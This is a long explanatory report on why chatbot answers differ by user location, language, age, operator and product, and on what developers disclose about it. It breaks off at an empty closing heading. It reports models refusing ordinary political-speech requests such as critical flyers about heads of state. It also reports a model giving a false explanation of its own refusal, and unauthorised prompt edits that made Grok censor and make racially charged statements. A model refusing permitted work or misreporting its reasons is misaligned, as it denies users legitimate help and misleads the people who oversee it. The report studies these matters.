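# Should AI developers publish how their models' behaviour varies by region, user and operator?

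## What does it mean for a model to behave differently by region, user or operator?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company trains a model on a very large body of text, then offers it in many countries and languages, through its own chatbot and through products that other businesses build. The model's answers can depend on where users are, which language they write in, what the company knows about them, and which company's product they are using. Companies have publicly described some of these variations. Others come from instructions that users never see, and some are unknown even to the company that trained the model.

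Suppose that, in the same week, four people ask for a protest flyer criticising the King of Thailand, where insulting the monarchy is a crime. An adult in Melbourne asks ChatGPT in English. Another adult asks ChatGPT in Thai from Bangkok. A fifteen-year-old in Toronto asks ChatGPT in English, from an account that records her age. A hotel guest in Hamburg types the request in German into the hotel website's booking assistant, which runs on the same OpenAI model as ChatGPT. One of them might get a sharply critical flyer, another a bland one and another a refusal, while the hotel's assistant might offer help with a booking instead.

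The four people are invented, but refusals of this kind do happen. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In that test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused a request made from Australia for a flyer against the Thai king, citing Thailand's lèse-majesté laws.

### Where the answer can change

Differences begin with the training data. Much of the Thai text about the monarchy comes from people who live under the law that protects it, so a model may learn to write about the king differently in Thai and in English. Governments also publish a good deal of the text themselves. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which cites work by Waight and colleagues on state media's influence on language models, put state media's share of web data at up to 17.8% for Uyghur. In English-language web data,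 outlets under state editorial control supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Chatbots now also search the web while they answer, so the same material can reach their answers that way too.

The developer then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, and the model learns much of what to refuse at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, for instance for one market or one customer. Both kinds of training change the model itself, so they affect every product built on that model. The Oversight Board notes that a business building on a model may find such a restriction much harder to override than one the business set itself. If OpenAI's training had made the model more likely to refuse requests for flyers about kings, the hotel could do little about it.

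The system prompt comes next. It is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, apply to every use of the model and cannot be overridden by anyone. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the instructions of the business that built the product, the user's instructions, and defaults that give way to context. The hotel's instruction to discuss only bookings therefore outranks the guest's request for a flyer, and OpenAI's system messages outrank the hotel's instruction. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 but left this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

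What the company knows about the user can enter at the same point. A web server receives an internet address, which gives a rough location, and an account may hold an age, a subscription plan and a record of past conversations. The developer can pass these facts to the model or use them to choose which rules apply. OpenAI allows system-level rules to vary with the product and with characteristics of the user, such as age. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 it added guidance on how its models should handle relationships with teenagers. That guidance does not obviously affect protest flyers, but a rule that did would reach the fifteen-year-old in Toronto the same way. What the model can gather from earlier conversations also overrides the weakest defaults in the Model Spec, so two adults in Melbourne might get different flyers.

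Filters are separate programs that check text on its way in or out of a model. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), ChatGPT appears to use one system to score both the user's request and the model's reply for categories such as violence, sexual content and self-harm, and to show the reply only if the system flags nothing. A model can therefore write the flyer without the user ever receiving it. The Oversight Board switched off the cloud providers' extra filters for its test, so those filters did not cause the refusals it counted.

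The request may also go to a different model from the one the user expects. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's notices, lists several examples. In March 2026 OpenAI made a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. In October it made GPT-6's replies shorter and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans and for anyone not signed in, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Businesses can also choose variants, such as a healthcare configuration that searches a dedicated index of medical evidence. Geography matters too, because GPT-6.1 Terra is unavailable to customers who require the computing to happen in the United Arab Emirates, wherever they are.

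Finally, a developer can block access to a model by closing a product to a country, an age group or a type of customer. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for the life sciences, only to organisations it has approved. If OpenAI had closed ChatGPT to Thailand, the adult in Bangkok would have seen a notice that the service was unavailable rather than a refusal.

### Differences that someone chose and differences that nobody chose

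The hotel's instruction about bookings and OpenAI's guidance on teenagers are deliberate variations. So is the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI is piloting for Estonian students, which is fitted to the local curriculum. Whoever makes a deliberate variation can list it, because it corresponds to a line of text, a setting or a training decision. The list can give the purpose of each variation and where it applies, even if nobody can foresee all its effects.

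Emergent variation results from training without anyone choosing it, and no written instruction specifies it. The developer has to find it as an outsider would, by sending the same request many times, changing one thing, and counting how often the answers differ.

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models with 60 short questions about public rules and services, such as unemployment insurance. The questions were asked in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. The models more often based their answers on China's rules when asked in Chinese, and more often gave American rules, comparisons between countries or general remarks when asked in English. Wang and Suresh reached four of the models through the companies' online services, which they warn may add hidden instructions about localisation, routing or safety. They ran the other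 three on local machines, where the companies could not add such instructions, and found the same pattern. In those three, the difference must come from the trained model or from the wording of the translated questions. It is hard to see why a developer would have wanted this difference, since a Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment benefit has no use for an answer about China.

The two kinds can also mix. Microsoft's Copilot blocked many questions about elections, which looks like a deliberate policy. But *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that it blocked 93% of prompts about EU elections in English and only 23% in Greek. The paper could not establish whether the gap came from missing data, a technical oversight or an unclear decision at Microsoft. An honest list of deliberate variations might have included "Copilot does not answer questions about elections", which would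 have been wrong for about three-quarters of the Greek prompts.

Asking a model why its behaviour varies does not reliably reveal the cause. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, its response cited a rule against such material about any political figure in any country. Yet in the same test it produced flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts for each. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, and it could not tell from the answers alone whether training data, later training or deliberate restrictions had produced the pattern.

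A duty to publish therefore requires developers to keep a list of deliberate variations, test for emergent ones, and release the test results with the date and model version, since the next version may behave differently.

### Location, language and the country in question

The adults in Melbourne and Bangkok differ in both location and language. If only the one in Bangkok gets a refusal, we can't tell which of these caused it. Both ask about Thailand, and the country a question is about is a third factor, easily confused with the other two. Separating the three factors takes three comparisons.

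| Factor | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| User's location | The English request goes out from Melbourne, then from Bangkok | Language, king, account and product |
| Language of the question | The user in Melbourne writes in English, then in Thai | Location, king, account and product |
| Country the question is about | The user in Melbourne asks about Thailand's king, then about Britain's | Location, language, account and product |

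Existing studies tend to isolate one factor. The Oversight Board sent every request in English from an Australian address and changed only the country the request was about. The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and 14% for five countries that do not. Those figures don't show what users inside Thailand see, and the Board says it did not set out to test location or language. Wang and Suresh instead changed the language and did not name the country in the question.

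A company that restricts an answer only for users in Thailand is like a social media company that blocks a post in one country and leaves it up elsewhere. The Oversight Board treats that as a less restrictive way to comply with a bad law. But a model that refuses a user in Melbourne because the question concerns Thailand extends Thai restrictions to a place where Thai law does not apply. A developer could truthfully announce that it applies Thai restrictions only in Thailand, even if its model still refuses to write a flyer for the user in Melbourne.

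### Who can see what

Four parties affect how a model behaves. The developer trains the model. The operator builds a product on it and writes the product's instructions, as the hotel did. The user asks the question. Governments make demands of the other three. OpenAI calls its business customers "developers", whereas Anthropic calls them "operators" in the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. "Operator" is clearer, because it keeps them distinct from the company that trains the model. When a company offers its own model directly to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it is both developer and operator, and the product is called first-party.

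None of the four sees everything. According to the Model Spec, OpenAI may insert system messages into an operator's traffic, and the operator may not know what they contain or even that they exist. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and may be unaware of instructions from either company. The developer's view is also limited, because the model gets no information about what the operator's product finally displays. The hotel's software, for example, could cut a reply in half before the guest reads it.

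Governments are the hardest party to observe. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, campaigners, investors and academics, sorts government interventions into five types in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*: binding law, non-binding standards, investment, procurement, and diffuse or informal influence. Anyone can read a statute, but informal influence, such as a private request from an official, is often less transparent, and the user in Melbourne cannot distinguish its effects from those of an old newspaper archive in the training data. A government knows what it asked for, but unless the law entitles it to more information, it may have to test the chatbot like everyone else to learn whether the answers changed.

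### The possible answers

People who want to close these gaps, or who think that some of them should stay, have five main courses to choose from.

- Publish everything: developers release all the instructions, filter rules and test results that shape answers, as Anthropic already does for one layer by posting the text of a Claude system prompt.
- Publish a record of the differences: developers keep a public list of their deliberate variations, with the reason for each and where it applies, and leave the underlying text private.
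- Notify only the affected user: the person whose answer the company withheld or changed gets a message explaining why, which OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises for content that ChatGPT omits for legal reasons.
- Tell only auditors or regulators: people with a duty of confidence examine the differences, and the public relies on their judgement.
- Avoid variation altogether: developers give everyone the same behaviour, and leave a market if its government will not accept that.

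A developer can combine these courses. The Oversight Board wants developers to disclose publicly how they respond to government requests, to notify users when legal restrictions or government pressure shape an answer, and to give operators standard documentation about the model. Avoiding variation altogether is the only one of these courses that a developer can't adopt just by deciding to. It can stop writing regional instructions, but the language effect that Wang and Suresh measured would remain until someone found it and trained it out of the model.

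## Which differences have developers built in, and what have they told the public?

On 6 February 2026 OpenAI published a policy on localisation, which means adapting its models to particular countries. The same day, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was building a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with a local political outlook and limits on speech. In the policy, OpenAI makes specific promises about what a local version may change and what users will learn about it. Those promises cover fewer products than they appear to, and they probably don't cover the UAE government's version.

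### OpenAI's promises about localisation

OpenAI argues that only a few countries can build a leading model themselves, so most will want to adapt an existing one. It runs a programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, and reports that officials keep asking for "sovereign AI they can build with us". It thinks a local system should speak with local accents, respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values. Few people will object to local accents, but adapting a model to laws and values is more contentious. In Thailand, for example, both affect what people may write about the king.

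The main limit is that in ChatGPT and any other product OpenAI offers directly to consumers, localisation may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the adult in Bangkok asks how many people Thailand has prosecuted for insulting the monarchy, ChatGPT could reply in formal Thai and use the proper royal titles. It should still give the same figure as in Melbourne and the same weight to critics of the law.

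The protest flyer fits this rule less well, because a flyer is advocacy and readers don't expect it to present a balance of facts. ChatGPT could refuse to write one for a user in Bangkok without altering any facts.

A second promise covers such a refusal if the law is the reason for it. When ChatGPT omits content because of a legal requirement, OpenAI commits to saying so in the response and giving the type of information removed and the reason, but not the missing content. It also commits to identifying any information it adds. The adult in Bangkok should therefore see a message saying that ChatGPT has left out criticism of the king because Thai law forbids it.

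A request from an official for gentler answers is not a "legal requirement", and neither is a sales team's worry about a contract. OpenAI gives the marking of legal omissions only as an example of a broader promise, that people will have insight into the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour. That promise could be read generously to cover informal requests too, but OpenAI hasn't committed itself to that reading.

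OpenAI also can't mark an omission that it doesn't know about. If ChatGPT's training text makes it milder about Thailand's king when it answers in Thai, no notice will appear, because nobody has applied a rule.

### Exceptions in the Model Spec

Just over three months before the policy, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) made a similar commitment with an exception. It says that localisation in consumer products should never override any rule above the lowest level of authority, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The protected rules include objectivity. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, an OpenAI post from March 2026, classes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, which puts them one level above the lowest.

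OpenAI's February policy repeats the commitment but leaves out the exception. The difference would matter if, for example, a government required publishers to describe a disputed province as its own. The October 2025 wording would let ChatGPT present that description as settled fact because the law requires it, but the February wording would not, because localisation may not change the substance. The promise to identify added information suggests a possible compromise in which ChatGPT includes the official description and labels it as a legal requirement, though OpenAI has not said this explicitly in either document.

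In the March post, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its first-party products. This promise doesn't cover other ways of changing a model's answers, such as fine-tuning. The February policy applies to localisation by any method, so it protects users better.

OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. The company no longer writes a blog post about every update, as it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, but it said it would regularly post new versions in a public code repository. Anyone who wants to know whether the exception for legal compliance has changed has to compare those versions.

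OpenAI promises much less for products that it does not offer directly to consumers. The table combines the February policy with the October 2025 text of the Spec.

| Commitment | ChatGPT for the public | ChatGPT subscription run by an organisation | Product built by an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Applies | Applies | Applies |
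| Localisation does not override the Spec's firmer rules | Applies, with the exception for legal compliance in the 2025 text | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Replies mark content omitted for legal reasons | Applies | No promise | No promise |

OpenAI says the consumer principles may not make sense in every case, so it encourages businesses and organisations to follow them but doesn't require it. It also says users can always get a transparent experience from its own consumer products. That is a fair answer for the hotel guest in Hamburg, who can close the booking assistant and open ChatGPT. It is less help to people who can't choose the product, such as a pupil whose school provides one app or a trader whose import permit depends on a ministry's system.

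### The school version in Estonia

In its policy, OpenAI gives only one existing example of localisation, a pilot programme for students in Estonia, and describes it in a single sentence about local curricula and teaching methods. Other organisations have published far more about how the pilot's app behaves.

The pilot is part of AI Leap, a national programme that covers all 154 of Estonia's upper secondary schools. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study written with help from AI, gives the example of a student who asks for an essay about Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay, while the AI Leap app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is pressed for time. The app gives brief answers, and outside language lessons it always writes them in Estonian. If a conversation contains warning signs, it can direct the student to Estonian support services.

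Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for the app's behaviour, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes and asks them to explain their reasoning. According to Apolitical, the programme continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short. Ivo Visak of AI Leap told the e-Governance Academy that this version holds back from giving the full answer, unlike standard chatbots. Ten high schools tried it between mid-October and mid-December 2025, and Visak said students reported trusting it more.

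OpenAI and its partners seem to have produced most of this with a prompt. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room*, an account of a hackathon in Estonia, refers to prompts customised to Estonian teaching and culture. A timetable that Visak (2025) presented lists the development of a "master prompt", followed by a test period and a choice among adapted models. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* adds that the Estonian Language Institute helps to refine the models' language and cultural accuracy. These sources do not make clear whether OpenAI also fine-tuned a model for Estonia.

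An Estonian parent can therefore find out what the app is for and roughly how it differs from ChatGPT. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Apolitical's case study includes the master prompt, the full list of 19 criteria or the app's scores on them, so the parent cannot check whether the prompt matches the psychologists' criteria.

OpenAI's distinction between tone and substance does not fit the app especially well. Asking questions instead of writing an essay changes more than the tone, but it does not change any facts about Greek gods. OpenAI's rule has no obvious place for differences in what a product will do for its user, which is the largest difference in Estonia and also the one at issue with the flyer.

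Following the local curriculum comes closer to breaking OpenAI's promise that localisation never affects the balance of facts. A history syllabus is a selection of facts, and Estonian and Russian syllabuses would include different ones about 1940, when the Soviet Union annexed Estonia. An app that follows the Estonian syllabus may well present a different balance of facts from ChatGPT elsewhere. Most people would call that ordinary schooling, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise.

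Strictly, the promise may not apply to the app, even though OpenAI's policy mentions the app as an example of localisation. When OpenAI first announced the Estonian agreement, it said it would provide the government with ChatGPT Edu, a version for education systems. A ministry or a school runs such a subscription, so the app belongs in the middle column of the table and appears to fall outside the policy's firmest commitments.

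Many people are already affected, though the sources count different things. In a May update on its education programme, OpenAI (2026) said ChatGPT Edu reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers in Estonia. Apolitical counts 7,700 students who had activated accounts by March, just under half of whom used the app each week. The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial with roughly 20,000 students, and OpenAI has committed to publishing the findings. The trial should show whether the app helps students learn, but it isn't designed to show whether they receive different facts.

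### The version for the UAE government

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor, describes a much more contentious product. OpenAI was building it with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the UAE government to use. It was to be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and might come with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

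That last detail comes from one unnamed person and describes what a customer hoped for when the two companies had not settled the specifics, so it does not show that OpenAI agreed. OpenAI officials did confirm that a government version was in development, but this was not in the policy the company published that day.

OpenAI planned to make the changes by fine-tuning, because retraining a whole model for one country would cost too much. Restrictions added this way would be part of the trained model, so publishing the system prompt would not reveal them.

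Ordinary ChatGPT was to remain available in the UAE. Albergotti reports that it would work as it does elsewhere, except for content that Emirati law prohibits, and that OpenAI planned to tell users when a request ran into such a restriction. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates local law. This notice would give residents using the public version some protection that officials using the government's version might lack.

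A government version is not a product that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so under the wording of the policy and the 2025 Spec, OpenAI could encourage the UAE government to keep the balance of facts intact but could also accept a refusal. The promise to mark omissions would not apply either.

OpenAI's red lines would still apply, since it imposes them on every deployment and names OpenAI for Countries. They prohibit using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" and for eroding participation in civic processes. A critic could argue that a chatbot that quietly steers thousands of people towards the monarchy's view is manipulation at scale. OpenAI could reply that a civil servant who opens a ministry's chatbot expects the ministry's position, just as a reader of a government press release does. That reply is reasonable as long as only officials use the chatbot. It would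 be much weaker if the government put the same version on a public website, where people might mistake it for the standard ChatGPT.

Nine months later, the public still had no clear account of what became of the project. In May OpenAI named the UAE among the first countries in its education programme, which includes localised learning tools. On 2 November the company signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one covers a system that helps officials check permit and certificate applications against the government's rules, beginning with food imports. In another, the G42 subsidiary Inception42 agreed to spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools.

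Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which carries the state news agency's text, doesn't mention a specially tuned chatbot, a political line or speech restrictions. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, Essaid (2026) reported that a senior Abu Dhabi official said the partnership had begun early in the year. That matches the date of Semafor's story, but it doesn't establish that the permit system and the tuned chatbot are the same project. OpenAI and G42 may have dropped the chatbot, made it part of the five-year agreement or put it into use without announcing it.

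The permit system lets officials trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and the officials make the final decision. Users of a localised chatbot might wish they could trace its answers in the same way. Abu Dhabi evidently considers it practical to show officials which rule produced a result, at least for food imports.

Other governments have their own versions too. Nover's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Gov* describes a ChatGPT for US agencies that resembles the business version, with extra security for sensitive, non-public information. According to the published description of the Abu Dhabi permit system, its computing takes place in data centres inside the UAE. These details about security and data location matter to a government buyer, but they don't show whether the answers differ.

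### Teenagers, approved professionals and images of real people

OpenAI has been much more open about the rules for minors. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for users aged 13 to 17 that the company launched in August 2026. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The version has stronger protections on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit material. Under the updated rules for minors, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

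OpenAI published those rules in the Model Spec. Its system cards, the reports it issues with new models, now also include tests of how well the models meet the standards for teenagers. A reader can find out that the variation exists, what it is meant to achieve and how well the models did on the tests. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for Estonia or the UAE.

The fifteen-year-old in Toronto could work out from these documents that politics is not on the list of protected areas, so her flyer about the Thai king should get the same treatment as an adult's. But if ChatGPT classifies her request as an attempt to shortcut a school assignment, it can redirect her to a study mode that takes her through the work step by step. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate for its age estimates, so an adult who gets the teenagers' version by mistake cannot tell how common that is.

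Like the Estonian app, this version steers students away from finished homework and towards working out the answer. OpenAI now offers that approach to teenagers generally. The difference was originally regional but is now partly one of age, so someone who compared Estonian pupils with adults abroad could easily attribute it to the wrong cause.

Developers can also give professionals more access than the public has. OpenAI, for example, restricts its life sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, to approved organisations. This kind of variation is easier to notice because the restricted version has its own name, so people outside the approved group know it exists even if they can't see how it would answer their questions.

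xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, introduced a restriction by location in January 2026. Users and regulators in several countries had objected to sexualised images that Grok made of real people. The company responded in part by blocking images of real people in underwear, bikinis and similar clothing in places where they are illegal. This is a geo-gated refusal, meaning one that applies only to users in certain places, and here the restriction protects the people in the pictures. It is a reminder that regional differences need not be a concession to a censor.

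Under a rule like this, users still have to find out where such images are illegal. Laws differ on whether the offence is making the picture or sharing it, and on how much clothing the person must be shown wearing for the image to be legal. If xAI listed the countries where it blocks these images and the law it relies on in each, users could check whether the block applies and victims could check whether it works.

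### Who publishes system prompts

A developer that wants different behaviour in one country can write an instruction into the system prompt, as AI Leap's master prompt illustrates. Outsiders could read such instructions if companies published their prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared leading developers' practice in 2025, and the table gives its findings for six of them. The API in the table is the interface through which operators' software sends requests to a model.

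| Developer | System prompts published by late 2025 | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's website and mobile apps, with a log of changes | Descriptions of the model's tools, and products that operators build through the API |
| xAI | Grok on its own website and on X, the Grok bot on X, and text that xAI adds to requests through its API | Operators' own instructions |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek | None for their leading models | All instructions in this layer |

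Anthropic has published its prompts since August 2024. The Future of Life Institute notes that the programmer Simon Willison found the published text lacked the descriptions of Claude's tools. That omission could matter for regional differences, because the instructions for a search tool can include rules about when to search and which results to leave out.

xAI began to publish after two embarrassments. On two occasions somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. One change caused political censorship, and the other, in May 2025, led Grok to make racially charged statements. xAI then released the prompts in a public code repository and committed to keeping them up to date. The episodes also expose a weakness in any published list of deliberate variations. Someone at a keyboard chose each of those changes, but a list that xAI compiled from its approved decisions would have contained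 neither. Nor does a repository prove that the prompt in use is the one on display.

These disclosures would do little for the hotel guest in Hamburg. Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to products that operators build through its API, and no developer in the comparison publishes what its operators write. Only the hotel could reveal the instruction to discuss nothing but bookings. xAI's practice does help operators, because a business that builds on Grok can read the text xAI adds to its requests, but OpenAI's customers may not know that such messages exist.

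Meta and DeepSeek let people download some of their models. Someone who runs a downloaded model can write the system prompt and so knows exactly what is in it, but this doesn't tell people what system prompts the companies use in their own chatbots.

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec in place of its prompts. A prompt gives the exact wording of one layer of instructions, usually without reasons. The Spec includes reasons and worked examples, but it describes the behaviour OpenAI intends, typically up to three months ahead, and leaves out some internal policy distinctions. OpenAI also stresses that the Spec covers the model and not the rest of the product, such as memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. A regional filter could therefore change what reaches the user in Bangkok without contradicting the Spec.

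OpenAI says one purpose of the Spec is to help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The February policy can already do that. If ChatGPT refuses the adult in Bangkok because of Thai law and shows no notice, she can point to OpenAI's promise and call the missing notice a failure, whereas without a public commitment she could only guess what OpenAI intended. But she can't establish that Thai law was the reason for the refusal, so nobody outside OpenAI could prove that it had broken its promise.

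OpenAI also tests its own compliance. In March 2026 it released a small set of scenarios designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and it reported that its models had improved over time. The chart in its post breaks the scores down by section of the Spec. A breakdown by language or country would come closer to showing whether ChatGPT is as objective in Thai as it is in English.

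In the EU, a code of practice asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but this does not make the prompt public.

### What transparency reports count

OpenAI, like many technology companies before it, reports on its dealings with governments. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, it received 620 non-content requests, 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. All of these are requests for data about users, and "content" means material such as the text of their conversations, as opposed to account details. None of the three figures would include a government's request that OpenAI soften its models' answers about a king.

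On the same page, OpenAI says it made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the same six months. The page also links to annual reports under the EU's Digital Services Act and to a compliance plan for elections in Brazil. OpenAI promises to evaluate every request for user data carefully and gives officials a portal for submitting legal papers. The page describes no equivalent procedure for requests to change what ChatGPT tells people.

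A separate page, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), describes what the company does about material that may break the law or its own rules, including closing accounts and hiding custom versions of ChatGPT that users have made. OpenAI can also block search results, and it may decline to show websites that contain illegal content. If a court in one country bans a news site and ChatGPT stops using it there, its answers in that country may change because they will draw only on the remaining sources.

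Under the February policy, OpenAI should tell those readers that it left something out for legal reasons. The moderation page, last updated three months later, contains no such assurance. OpenAI says there only that it "may notify" people when it acts against their content or activity, and that they can appeal. Such a notice would go to a user whose account OpenAI suspends, but not to a reader whose answer is missing a source.

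The page links to separate explanations of how OpenAI complies with online safety laws in Britain and Australia and with a Brazilian law on children. It does not list the changes OpenAI has made for each country or give their number. A user who wants to know what differs in Thailand would find no entry for it.

Older technology companies offer a partial model. Albergotti points out that Facebook, Google and Apple have for years had to censor material to operate in some countries. Google publishes figures on government requests to remove items from services such as Search and YouTube. Each request concerns particular items, such as a video or a web page, so the number of items gives some idea of how much has been removed.

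This kind of counting is less informative for chatbots. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a government has no finished item to object to and is likely to ask for a rule about a subject. One request could then affect every answer ChatGPT gives in Thailand about the Thai king, while fifty others might each concern a single false statement about a private person. A report listing 51 requests would be accurate but would badly mislead anyone who took the number as a measure of how much had changed.

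## How much do answers change with place, language, user and product?

Several research groups have compared chatbots' answers and found large differences by language, by the country being asked about and by product. It is harder to show that a chatbot refuses more often because of where its user is. OpenAI's count of government requests does not measure how much ChatGPT's answers differ between, for example, Bangkok and Melbourne.

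### Where the user is

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented the largest study, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, at a security conference in February 2026. They gathered 1,118 statements and questions likely to make a model refuse, on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and dangerous subjects such as bomb-making. They put a selection to 15 models in 13 languages and collected more than 700,000 replies. Eight of the models were online services, which the researchers reached through servers in 12 countries so that each request seemed to come from a user there. They ran the others on their own machines, where a user's location can make no difference. The newest models date from the first half of 2025 and many are older, so all are several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026.

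The researchers counted both outright refusals (hard moderation) and evasive, partial or diluted answers (soft moderation). The soft category is broad enough to include a reply in which Gemini said it strongly disagreed with a prompt calling gay people a burden on society. A high moderation rate therefore doesn't always mean that users lost information they wanted. Moderated replies were shorter, though, with a median of 398 characters against 906 for the rest.

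Requests from Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that regulation, culture or infrastructure may explain this, but the mix of models may also explain it. Only three of the eight online models were available in Russia: DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2. These included the model with the highest moderation rate of any in the study (Claude, at 38.4%) but not the one with the lowest (GPT-4.1, at 20.6%).

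DeepSeek's online service moderated about 30% of its replies across all locations. If Grok 2 did the same, the three models available in Russia would average roughly 33% even without treating Russians differently. The Russian figure for political subjects was also 15% below average, which is odd if Russian censorship explains the total. Lipphardt and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could compare how these three models behave in Russia and elsewhere. The averages for Cuba and Iran have a similar problem, because only DeepSeek was available there.

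Comparing one model's replies across countries avoids the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its replies about German politics when the requests came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil. It isn't obvious why German politics should be a more sensitive subject in India than in Germany. Each figure rests on roughly 250 replies, but to translations of only 20 statements, and the researchers drew half of those statements at random, possibly a different half for each country. They also chose this example because it varied so much, and extreme results often shrink when someone repeats the test.

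Location mattered less overall in this study than the other factors. For example, moderation rates differed far more between Claude and GPT-4.1 than between Cairo and Berlin. Rates ranged from 20.6% to 38.4% across models, and from 22.4% for Portuguese to 33.8% for Zulu across languages. The paper's statistics imply a standard deviation of only about 1.4 percentage points across the 12 locations.

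Location has a clearer effect on the sources chatbots find when they search the web. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini 300 questions about shops, services, prices and public offices, and collected 31,200 answers. They scored the overlap between two answers' sources from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical lists). Sources can change even when the same question is repeated from the same place, so they ran every query twice and counted only the loss of overlap beyond that variation.

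Gemini's answers depended on the country of the user's internet connection. Changing that country cut the overlap by 0.43 for questions such as "best plumber near me" and by 0.23 for questions unrelated to place, such as which robot vacuum cleaner is best. ChatGPT ignored the connection and used a location that an operator's software can declare when it sends the request. Moving that location to another country cut the overlap by 0.28 for "near me" questions and by 0.43 for questions about things like prices and laws. Without a declared location, ChatGPT often asked for a postcode, or else searched as if the user were somewhere in the United States.

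If ChatGPT takes a user's location from a signal other than the connection, testing it through a server abroad will find no difference even where real users would see one. Lipphardt and colleagues changed only the connection, so their results for OpenAI's models may reveal little about how those models treat a user whose location they know. OpenAI does use the connection for some purposes, since it refused all requests from Russia and China. Chen and Koudas tested small models on commercial questions, so it is unclear whether political answers follow the same pattern.

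Telling a model where the user is can also change its answers to requests that have nothing to do with place. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor involving time" and attached the name of one of 193 countries. One model, told that its user was in Kiribati, replied that time was a tide in Kiribati. The models mentioned the place in 3.8% to 31.7% of answers, depending on the model and on where the researchers put the information, compared with at most 0.04% when no country was attached.

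The lowest figure was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the country in the system prompt. The same model reached 16.0% when the country was in a user profile above the request. Even a profile that gave the location as "Unknown" raised the rate for Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, to as much as 2.9%. Some of its answers referred to the locals of "Unknown" as if it were a real place.

The test itself may have caused part of the effect, because the researchers' system prompt also told the models to "avoid being generic", and naming a place is an easy way to do that. The user profile alone, without that instruction, produced rates of 9.3% to 22.3%. The count covers only explicit place names, so it would miss an answer that adopted local attitudes without naming a place.

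A developer that passes a user's location to the model so that it applies one country's law could therefore unintentionally change many other answers. Refusals may be less sensitive to location. Lipphardt and colleagues added a location to the prompts for one model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found no significant change in moderation. None of these studies tested a political request from Thailand, so they don't show whether the adult in Bangkok would get the flyer.

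### Which country the question is about

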